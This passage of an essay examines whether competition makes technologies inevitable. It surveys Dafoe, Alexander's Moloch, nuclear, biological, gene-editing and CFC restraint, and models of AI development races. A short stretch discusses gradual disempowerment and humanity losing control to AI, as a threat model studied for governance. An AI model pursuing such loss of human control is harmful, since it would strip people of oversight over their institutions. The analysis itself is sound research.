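The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who later joined Google DeepMind, offered a general theory of such cases in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. Historians who study inventions in detail tend to reject it, because they find people with rival ideas making decisions. Scholars who study centuries at a time find it more plausible. Dafoe thinks both groups may be right about what they study. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he compared the first group to people who explain ripples on water by the wind, and the second to people who explain the tides by the Moon.

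An old argument against determinism is that technology only opens a door. Dafoe answers that military and economic competition "forces us through". Many groups may ignore a useful invention, but once one group gains an advantage from it, the others have to adopt it or lose resources to that group.

Dafoe's main example is Japan, whose rulers turned away from firearms for about two hundred years. They brought the gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns. Dafoe says Japan lost the technology, although historians have questioned how completely it gave up its guns. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. When the Japanese asked whether he would bring his ships again, he said he would bring more. After about fifteen years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

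Perry changed Japan without conquering it. Dafoe points out that people also respond to competition they expect. A government can imagine losing a war and reform before anyone attacks, just as aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel so that they don't have to learn from crashes.

The writer Scott Alexander gave a bleaker version in his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), named after a god to whom parents were said to sacrifice children in return for victory in war. He imagines rats arriving on an island with so much food that they have time to make art. Their numbers grow until food runs short. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and fewer of its members starve. After enough generations, no artists remain, and the rats are as hungry as before.

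Alexander thinks human beings have avoided the same fate so far because they have had resources to spare, because even a cruel employer has to let workers sleep, because companies and politicians have to please customers and voters, and because people can sometimes coordinate. He fears that technology will remove most of these protections. For example, a coffee grower has to offer conditions that workers will accept, but only until a machine can pick the coffee. He hopes that a superintelligent AI that shares human values will end the competition.

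### The three ways out

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The result must be lastingly and significantly different from anything the world's most powerful actors would have picked beforehand. A compromise that leaves everyone slightly dissatisfied doesn't count, nor do markets or elections that people set up on purpose.

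This could happen in two ways. If technology eventually stops advancing, the practices that compete best at that level of technology may spread everywhere and remain. Or competition may already have shaped what the competitors want by the time any of them can stop and choose. Assadi's example is a world run by digital minds, which could copy and modify themselves. Minds that enjoyed work, or feared failing at it, might multiply at the expense of the rest. In an extreme case he takes from Bostrom, the minds might stop being conscious if consciousness didn't help them compete.

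A world government could prevent this by banning practices that are profitable or militarily useful but harmful in the long run. Bostrom wants an authority above states to prevent catastrophes, and Assadi's reason is similar. No state has ever ruled the whole world, but Assadi thinks uneven growth could change that. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. A country that started with 15 per cent and made a similar leap might be able to conquer everyone else. Assadi is wary of this route because a world tyranny would have no rivals to overtake it and no neighbours to show its subjects a better life.

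Strong multilateral coordination would serve the same purpose without a common ruler, as it did on a small scale among the fishers of Alanya. One difficulty is that an agreement can change the balance of power it is based on. Suppose two countries both believe that the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over some territory. They could avoid the war by giving the first country 60 per cent of the territory, but this would make it stronger, and it might then demand the rest.

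Machines that enforce treaties might help if both sides could trust them. A 2015 programming contest showed why the sides might not. Entrants had to write a nuclear inspection program that cheated but looked honest to expert readers. The winning program could pass off an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could have claimed credit for dismantling fakes while keeping its weapons.

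A strong defensive advantage would let each group ignore its competitors. Foragers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers couldn't reach them by sea. The sea also protected Japan until steamships arrived. An invention made elsewhere can remove this kind of protection, so a defensive advantage would have to hold against future weapons too.

Assadi combines the three conditions in a formula:

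P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Suppose, for illustration, that each condition has a 30 per cent chance of holding if the earlier ones fail. The chance that none holds is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. To bring that below 5 per cent with equal chances, each condition would have to be more than 63 per cent likely. The chances may also be linked. If people too suspicious to form a world government had only a 10 per cent chance of coordinating without one, the chance that none holds would rise from 34 to 44 per cent.

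Assadi calls the result a lower bound because a world government might fail to restrain competition or might later collapse. He also says the figure should be lower if humanity may go extinct or lose control to AI first. With a 10 per cent chance of that, it falls from 34 per cent to about 31.

The bound also makes the more doubtful assumption that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three conditions fail. Patchy agreements and moderately good defences might still preserve much of what people value. If only half of the worlds without any of the three conditions led to a future nobody wanted, the 34 per cent would fall to 17 per cent. So the formula is most useful for finding out what someone who dismisses the danger is relying on.

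### Losing influence one step at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how something similar could happen as AI improves, even if no AI system ever rebels. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Pay for work has made up about 60 per cent of US output for over a century, and workers spend that money on things people want. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and officials can refuse an order.

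If AI can do work better and more cheaply than people, competitive pressure will push companies to give up close human oversight. A state that keeps people in charge of its defence may fear falling behind its rivals. Once most tax revenue comes from AI, a government has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their people. Culture could change in the same way, as AI systems produce more of what people read and watch and become their companions.

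People might lose control but stay rich, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses could outbid them for land and energy. Solving one problem can worsen another. For example, if the state taxed AI companies to give everyone an income, people would have money but would rely on a government that no longer needed them.

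Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the people who organise against what they dislike. He also thinks that expectations alone can cause upheaval, as when customers ruin a sound bank because they believe it is about to fail. He borrows the image of technology as an open door from the historian Alex Roland, but for Roland people decide whether to go through it.

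This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which society slides towards disaster without resistance. But Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist, and they answer that companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect the public to resist, but not to expect it to win. Citizens still hold the votes and do most of the work, so they start from a much stronger position than the foragers did, and they have reason to act while both are true.

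### Reasons to doubt that competition decides everything

Rich societies keep many practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage. Assadi's example is that many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Constitutions and religions have also lasted for centuries, though they are not obviously the most competitive ones available. A country far above subsistence can survive such choices.

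Assadi suspects that this freedom is temporary. If people can get only so much wealth from a fixed stock of resources, income per person must stop growing, and a rising population could then push it back down. This may be very far off for humans, who take decades to raise children, but it could happen much sooner for digital minds that can copy themselves.

Rapid change also weakens selection, because an institution that suits one level of technology may not have time to spread before the technology changes again. Assadi again warns that selection could become stronger if technological change slowed down.

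The blog Nintil argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are 100 per cent selfish, when being 95 per cent selfish would change the outcome. A little generosity can rescue a group from free riding, but it helps less where the generous die out. If 95 per cent of the rats are artists and the rest multiply 10 per cent faster in each generation, the artists become a minority after 31 generations. To last, generosity would need either plentiful food or an agreement that binds the others.

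An unchosen future also need not be bad. Most people alive today are richer and live longer than nearly all their ancestors, and no one planned the route from the first farms to modern medicine. A council of foragers that banned farming might also have prevented these gains. But Assadi argues that being competitive and being good are different properties, so they are unlikely to match perfectly, and even a decent future could fall far short of the best one.

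AI might give people more control over the distant future than they have ever had. Human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. An AI system need not age, could store its goals with protection against copying errors, and might be reset if its goals drifted. If such systems enforced the laws, a society's values could last indefinitely. But Assadi would count this as humanity choosing its future even if only "some group of humans" had picked the goals, so most people could hate a chosen future. He also doubts that AI systems will easily prove their intentions to each other by sharing their code, because future systems may understand their own workings no better than we understand our brains.

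### Four thousand years or four

Farming spread extremely slowly. According to *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India*, it began to replace foraging in India about 8,000 years ago, but became the main way of life in the fertile north only about 4,000 years ago, and took longer still in the south. The change in the north took some 160 generations, which gave a small advantage plenty of time to add up.

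A race between AI developers may last only a few years. Suppose a careless company and a careful one start at the same size, and the careless one grows 10 per cent a year relative to the other. After fifty years it would be 117 times as large, but after three years it would be only a third larger, and the careful company would still be in business. Selection could decide which company prevails that quickly only if carelessness brought a huge advantage. If carelessness doubled the company's relative size every year, it would be eight times as large after three years. That might happen if a small lead in AI helped a company build the next system much faster.

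Fear of losing can work faster than selection, as it did in Japan. But when fear drives a company, much depends on whether its leaders are right about their rivals, and new information could change their minds. Foragers had no such chance to reconsider, because they lived in thousands of bands, most of which never met, and couldn't have known what farming would do to their descendants. The heads of the leading AI companies know one another and discuss the dangers in public.

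Farming is a closer parallel to the gradual replacement of workers and officials by AI, which could take decades and involve millions of separate decisions, most of them sensible for whoever makes them. An employer who lets an AI system handle the accounts isn't choosing a society in which people have no influence, any more than the first person to plant barley was choosing a world of farms. By the time the combined effect of these decisions became obvious, the people who could have done the work might have retired, with nobody trained to replace them.

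## Dangerous technologies that were held back, and some that were not

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that people leave useful technologies alone all the time. Dafoe's theory of competition implies that they will seldom do so if a rival could gain from the technology. Grace was answering people who feared that AI might kill everyone but dismissed any attempt to slow it down as futile or extreme.

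Grace lists valuable technologies that people have slowed or abandoned over worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) and much medical research. For example, the American drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year. Even a technology that nobody opposes can be slow to develop. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody tried seriously to turn it into a drug until 1939, though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

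Her list is good evidence that restraint is common, but some of the technologies on it are still in wide use. American companies frack on a huge scale, and France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power. If harm grows with the amount people build, restraint in half the world prevents about half the harm. Such partial restraint would achieve very little against a technology that one builder could use to ruin everyone.

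Grace also thinks coordination can be simpler than people imagine. It doesn't require a treaty among all countries that each has a reason to break. Without any agreement, nearly everyone avoids eating sand because they know it would do them no good. Hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, even if they find them beautiful, because it would look odd. If a dangerous AI system would be bad even for whoever built it, accurate information might be enough to stop most people from building it. Countries might also pass similar laws separately because they have similar interests.

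But eating sand gives no one an advantage over others. Coordination is harder when those who hold back may lose to those who go ahead, and nuclear weapons are the clearest example.

### The bomb and the nine countries that have it

In March 1946 a US State Department committee, advised by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed putting nuclear technology under international control. Its *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concluded that inspection alone couldn't prevent countries from making bombs. A reactor that supplies heat and power also produces plutonium, so inspectors would have to work out what its owners intended. It also argued that a ban would encourage rival nations to cheat.

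The committee proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Inspectors would no longer need to judge anyone's intentions, because a mine or reactor opened by anyone else would itself be a warning. The committee traced the danger to nations' rivalry over nuclear technology and wanted to take that technology away from them rather than rely on them to become kinder.

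The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June. In his speech, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said that fear had never stopped people from using a weapon and that the problem was "more of ethics than of physics". He still demanded that violators be sure of punishment and that the great powers lose their right to veto it. Hobbes would have approved of that enforcement, but the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the system was working, which would leave it armed in the meantime.

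Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, though only the United States had any. The veto would stay. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that Baruch's plan was lopsided too, because it began with a survey of Soviet resources. The Americans could have learned Soviet secrets and then backed out before giving up anything important. In December 1946 ten countries voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

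Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. They can't imagine any inspections that would have given the Americans enough information without Stalin seeing them as a threat to his country's existence. Stalin had also committed himself to building a bomb and didn't appear to fear an arms race. *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, suggests that he and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but didn't necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable.

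American officials mostly looked no more than a decade ahead and expected to keep their nuclear monopoly for years. People in Washington joked that the Russians couldn't smuggle in a bomb in a suitcase because they hadn't learned to make suitcases. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Together, the two countries had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

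This episode is weak evidence for any single premise of the argument, although a pessimist could use it to support nearly all of them. Distrust, ambition, short-termism and error all pushed in the same direction, so removing any one of them might have changed nothing.

Later governments did better with the smaller aim of limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. When four countries had them, President Kennedy said in *The President's News Conference* (1963) that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s. He was defending talks on a nuclear test ban, so he had reason to describe a bad case. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although dozens have the money and skill to build them.

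Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept inspections, while the five countries that already had them promise to work towards disarmament. More than 190 countries have signed it, and only North Korea has left. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, no country has produced a nuclear weapon while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

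Oppenheimer's group would have found that surprising, because the treaty lets countries run their own reactors and relies on inspectors to catch cheating. It was easier to agree on than Baruch's plan because it let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. Washington and Moscow couldn't agree to give up their own bombs, but China's first test, in 1964, had surprised them both, and neither wanted more countries to follow.

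Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency have missed a good deal of nuclear activity. In 1991, after the Gulf War, coalition forces found that Iraq had a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kilograms the agency counts as enough for a bomb. The agency then began checking for hidden sites as well as declared ones, but it still largely missed a Syrian facility that Israel bombed in 2007.

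Sceptics think the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) mainly attracted countries that didn't want a bomb anyway. Suppose 90 countries out of 100 have no interest in nuclear weapons and sign, while the other ten refuse to sign and build them. The treaty would appear to work perfectly even though it had done nothing. The real pattern looks a little like this, since India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Statistical studies haven't settled the matter. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* mentions 13 of them, with varying results.

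Nuclear inspections have several times exposed information that led to sanctions or threats, including against Iran and North Korea. The risk of discovery has probably deterred other governments, though nobody can count how many. So the Non-Proliferation Treaty very likely made secret programmes harder. It probably isn't the only reason more countries didn't build a bomb, because American promises of protection also gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less need for one.

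These arrangements are now in poor shape. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, puts the world's total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026. The total is far below its peak of about 70,000 in the 1980s, but *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the number available for use rose by roughly 130 in a year. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February. In the same month the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and President Trump said the aim was to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Bombing may destroy a nuclear programme, but it can also leave outsiders knowing less about what remains. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that Iran hasn't let inspectors into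 the sites that the United States bombed in June 2025.

### Gene splicing and edited embryos

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it inside bacteria. Some of them worried that they might create a new disease by accident. In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by the biochemist Paul Berg and including James Watson, published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to postpone the experiments that seemed most dangerous, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics.

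About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated risk. For riskier experiments, they would use weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory, and they would avoid a few experiments entirely. The next year the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants. As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the moratorium. The feared epidemics never came, and the government began to relax the rules in 1979.

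Few laboratories could do this work, and most of them depended on a handful of public funders. Their staff would also have been the first to fall ill if an experiment had gone wrong. The moratorium lasted about seven months, so nobody gave up much by observing it. It was closer to Hume's example of two neighbours agreeing to drain a meadow than to his example of a thousand people trying to do the same.

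The prospect of profit soon made restraint harder. In 1977 a San Francisco laboratory, competing with others to copy the gene for insulin, used a piece of bacterial DNA before the authorities had certified it. The researchers destroyed the results and started again. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Asilomar as a success but warns that commercial rivals rarely hold back as scientific ones can. Its example is the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid while trying to catch up with Airbus. This is a good reason not to rely on companies to regulate themselves, but a weaker reason to doubt rules that bind all of them, because such rules would have slowed Airbus too.

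Editing human embryos has been a harder test of scientists' self-restraint, because the changes pass to later generations. In 2015 scientists at an international meeting declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and society broadly agreed to it. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that he had done it anyway. He had tried to make twin girls resistant to HIV, although doctors already had simpler ways to keep them from catching it from their father. Scientists in China and abroad condemned him, and in December 2019, after a third edited child had been born, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

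Grace mentions this case because countries converged on similar rules without any world government. A survey published in 2020 found that 75 of 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited such pregnancies and that none expressly allowed them. No other scientist announced such a birth in the years that followed. But the rules didn't stop He, who was punished only afterwards. Society could absorb that failure because it affected only three children.

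Short-termism may even help sustain the norm against editing embryos. A government that wanted healthier or cleverer citizens would have to wait twenty years for edited babies to grow up, so no minister has to fear that a rival country will pull ahead before the next election. Private demand could still weaken the norm, and by 2025 American start-ups were raising money for research on embryo editing.

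### A ban without inspectors

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it to. President Nixon's advisers thought germs were unreliable in battle. The country already had nuclear weapons, and it didn't want to show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on the same scale. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans developing, making or stockpiling such weapons, and nearly 190 countries have joined.

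The convention set up no inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had the veto that Baruch had wanted to remove.

Soviet leaders signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded their programme. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug and vaccine business, and tens of thousands of people took part. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

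A vaccine factory can look much like a biological weapons factory, and neither needs the huge plants required to enrich uranium. Without inspections, the Americans could not prove that they had stopped making biological weapons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet program Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. They were wrong, but their suspicion illustrates Hobbes's point that whoever keeps a promise first has no assurance that the other side will do the same.

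The United States and the Soviet Union signed the same treaty and neither faced inspections, but only the Soviet Union broke it, by building a vast programme. The treaty's design explains how the Soviet Union could cheat, but not why the United States didn't. Part of the answer is probably how the two states were governed, which is Waltz's second level. To cheat on the same scale, an American president would have had to hide tens of thousands of workers from Congress and the press.

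Countries spent years negotiating a system of inspections for biological weapons, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors wouldn't catch a determined cheat but might expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. Stalin had also refused foreign inspections. Still, most countries appear never to have built biological weapons, either because the norm against them worked or because they didn't think the weapons were worth having.

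### Ozone and carbon

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They soon tightened the treaty, and rich countries agreed to end almost all production by 1996.

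Every country in the United Nations has since joined. Together they have eliminated about 99 per cent of the substances the treaty controls. An international scientific panel concluded in 2022 that ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

Governments have done much worse on climate change. In 1992 they agreed to prevent dangerous warming. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding targets for rich countries, and the 2015 Paris Agreement let each country choose its own. But carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to about 38 billion in 2025. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and in January 2026 it left the Paris Agreement for the second time. The UN Environment Programme estimated in late 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8 degrees Celsius of warming by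 the end of the century.

Short-sightedness alone cannot explain why politicians acted on CFCs but mostly postponed the other problem, since much the same kinds of politicians faced the same kinds of elections in both cases. The harm from CFCs was distant too, because they stay in the air for decades and many of the cancers they caused would have appeared decades after that.

American politicians in the 1990s faced a far worse bargain on global warming than they had been offered on ozone. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that restricting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion over the long run. It put the benefits to Americans, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer, at about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone and $3.6 trillion if other countries joined in. By these estimates the United States would gain even by acting alone, so it didn't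 face a prisoner's dilemma. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein later compared these figures with an estimate that the Kyoto Protocol would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits. Later studies have found much greater damage from warming.

Ordinary discounting can justify either taking a precaution or rejecting it. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, it makes sense to pay 2 today to prevent a loss of 100 in thirty years, but not to pay 40. Phasing out CFCs was more like the cheap precaution. So short-termism is an obstacle mainly when the precaution is expensive.

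CFCs also had fewer producers than fossil fuels. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. After years of resisting controls, it announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and it was well placed to sell the substitutes. Almost everyone burns coal, oil or gas, or buys things from people who do, and for a long time the alternatives cost more.

The Montreal Protocol also banned trade in CFCs, and later in products containing them, with countries that stayed out. Suppose a country saves 5 units by continuing to use CFCs but loses 1 unit in trade for every ten countries that have joined. Staying out leaves it 3 units better off when there are twenty members, but 5 units worse off when there are a hundred. Such sanctions can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to a stag hunt, in which each country wants to join once enough others have. The members also set up a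 fund to help poorer countries pay for the change.

Cheating did occur, but scientists could detect it from the air without inspectors entering every factory. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The authorities there cracked down, and emissions had fallen again by 2019.

Fossil fuels have become easier to give up as the substitutes have improved, without people having to become more patient. Electricity from new solar plants cost about 90 per cent less in 2023 than in 2010, and the European Union has cut its emissions by more than a third since 1990.

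### Comparing the cases

The table separates gene splicing from embryo editing, and ozone from carbon, because they turned out differently. Its entries are rough judgements.

| | Who had to hold back | Gain from cheating | Ease of verification | Nearness of harm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Two rivals in 1946, dozens of capable states later | Very large | Moderate, with intrusive inspection | Obvious after Hiroshima | Arms race, but only nine nuclear states |
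| Gene splicing, 1974–75 | A small number of laboratories | Small at first | Moderate, through colleagues and funders | Laboratory staff at risk first | Moratorium held |
| Embryo editing | Many clinics and laboratories | Small and slow to arrive | Poor before a birth | Falls on the children | Three known births by 2019 |
| Biological weapons | Any state with a drug industry | Uncertain | Very poor | Hidden until use or a leak | Large Soviet violation |
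| CFCs | Few producers, many users | Small once substitutes existed | Good, through the air | Decades away, with an early warning | Nearly complete success |
| Fossil fuels | Almost everyone | Large, though shrinking | Fairly good | Gradual, over decades | Emissions still rising |

The number of parties predicts little, since two of them failed in 1946 and nearly 200 succeeded with CFCs. Verification doesn't decide the result by itself either. Governments can estimate one another's fossil fuel use quite well, but that hasn't made them cut it. The size of the gain from cheating fits the outcomes best. Restraint mostly held when the gain was small, and people achieved at most part of what they wanted when it was large. This pattern is worth taking seriously, but six cases with so many differences between them are too few to establish a general rule.

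### Were these technologies really tempting?

An obvious objection is that people hold back only from technologies they don't much want. Grace partly concedes this about weapons, saying that perhaps they "just aren't useful". In the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, her colleagues at AI Impacts have tried to find better examples, in which someone could have gained substantial value from a technology but gave it up because of harms that wouldn't directly affect them.

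AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* discusses three technologies that may have been held back. Geoengineering might bring benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, but climate scientists and activists have prevented most of the research. Regulation has made American nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build. Companies could have tested covid vaccines sooner by deliberately infecting volunteers, which might have saved many thousands of lives, but nobody did so until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

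These sums are large, but most of the benefit would have gone to the public. A vaccine maker that finished a month early would have saved many lives without necessarily earning much more. If a technology is worth a trillion dollars to the world and ten million to the company that builds it, the company gives up only ten million by holding back. AI Impacts considers uncertainty about who would have profited the biggest reason to doubt its own cases.

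Nuclear weapons are a better answer to the objection. They are plainly useful to a government that fears invasion, yet most governments capable of building them haven't. Alliances reduced the temptation for some of these countries, and the threat of sanctions or attack reduced it for others. Reducing temptation is one of the main ways restraint succeeds, so these cases count even though the bomb had become less attractive. It is less encouraging that the countries with the most to lose by disarming mostly kept their weapons.

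Regulators can also hold back a technology that others want, because they don't share in the profits. Hume wanted magistrates with no stake in most quarrels, and drug regulators come fairly close to that. They also have a reason to be careful, since people blame an official who approves something harmful but give little credit to one who approves something good. This incentive can make them too cautious, as the long ban on strep A trials suggests.

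### The disasters people remember

Another worry is that a search for examples of restraint will find the famous successes. One way to avoid this is to use a list that people made before they knew the outcomes. At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments renounced three methods of war: dropping explosives from balloons, firing shells that spread poison gas, and using bullets that expand in the body. In the First World War both sides bombed cities from the air and used gas. Armies have mostly kept to the ban on expanding bullets, which was probably the easiest to obey. Only one of the three bans clearly succeeded, although the great powers largely avoided using gas against each other's armies in the Second World War, when each expected the others to retaliate in kind.

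Memory can also make restraint seem rarer than it was, because people remember arms races but seldom remember weapons that nobody built. But some apparent successes are violations that nobody has found yet. Someone who praised the Biological Weapons Convention in 1978 could not have known about Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program.

Luck makes the record even less reliable for the worst dangers. Countries have avoided nuclear war since 1945, but if they had fought one, there might be nobody left to record it. If the annual risk of such a war had been 1 per cent, the chance of avoiding one for eighty years would still have been about 45 per cent, so survival is only weak evidence that people managed the danger well.

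### Where AI falls

Only a few developers can build frontier AI, so in the first column AI is closer to CFCs than to fossil fuels, but that number may grow. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord that even with security as strict as that at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs, key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind.

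The gain from cheating looks very large, and much of it would go to whoever cheated. AI Impacts expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. Zaidi and Dafoe add that a country gains little from extra nuclear weapons once it can survive an attack and strike back, but they see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. Earlier restraint did worst under these conditions. Grace's point about eating sand still matters, though, because a developer gains nothing from a system that destroys the developer too. The temptation to cheat therefore depends partly on how dangerous people believe AI is.

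An AI agreement would be difficult to verify because the purpose of a data centre, like that of a vaccine factory, is hard to tell, whereas a nuclear plant is recognisable early in its construction. Oppenheimer's group had the useful idea of restricting who may hold the essential material instead of judging what they intend to do with it. Some proposals for an AI agreement would restrict advanced chips in this way, but chips have far more ordinary uses than uranium does.

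People also disagree about how near the harm is. The governments that negotiated in 1946 had seen Hiroshima, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe describe the risk of AI accidents as subtler and more dependent on theory. A serious AI accident might change that. AI Impacts notes that accidents can shape opinion for decades, and that opponents of nuclear power still cite the Fukushima disaster of 2011. But an accident may lead to the wrong kind of restraint. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 was a strong argument for building safer reactors, but much of the public took it as a reason to have no reactors at all.

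AI developers have passed the stage at which Berg and his colleagues stopped. Those scientists paused before anyone had built an industry on gene splicing, and geoengineering's opponents discouraged research before many people had made careers in it. AI already has large companies, many researchers, and customers all over the world.

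## When rival AI developers would slow down out of self-interest

In the earlier cases, people mostly failed to hold back when cheating brought large gains, and the gain from pulling ahead in AI looks very large. But a developer's gain depends on what its rivals do and on whether it would survive getting ahead. Economists and philosophers have built simple models of when a purely self-interested developer would slow down. Building these models requires stating the assumptions under which racing is inevitable, though the models aren't evidence of how real companies behave.

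### A race won by cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a care level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's care level, and otherwise causes a disaster. If the winner chose a care level of 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 per cent.

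The teams also feel some enmity towards one another. At 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, except that skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. A team that reduces its care by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth its care s times the enmity e, so it gains εse/μ. But it also adds a risk of ε to the races it would have won anyway, which is one race in n if there are n teams. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

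s = μ / (e × n)

In the model, rival teams choose complete safety if μ is at least the number of teams multiplied by their enmity, e. The value of μ depends on the technology, and a larger μ means that skill counts for more and recklessness for less. With two bitter enemies (e = 1) and μ = 1, each team takes half the possible care, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five such teams, it is 80 per cent. Halving the enmity makes the two-team race completely safe and lowers the risk with five teams to 60 per cent.

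Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. If the two bitter enemies learn how skilled they are, the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent. When everyone's skill is public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.1, it chooses a care level of 0.1, and a disaster is 90 per cent likely. A later study, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, found that knowledge can raise or lower the danger, since rivals who discover that they are far apart may compete less.

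In this model, each team decides only once how careful to be, and some team always builds the AI. Nobody can propose that all the teams wait.

### When holding back is the best reply to holding back

In March 2026, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published an essay on capability restraint, which means deliberately slowing, limiting or stopping the development of more capable AI. It was the tenth in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Carlsmith works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but he wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He argues that an AI race may well be a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. People often assume it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side rushes whatever the other does.

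He imagines that your country and a rival could each build a superintelligent AI. You think the risk of human extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds it first and 60 per cent if your rival does. If neither rushes, the risk is only 10 per cent, and the surviving world is somewhere between the one you would have shaped and the one your rival would have.

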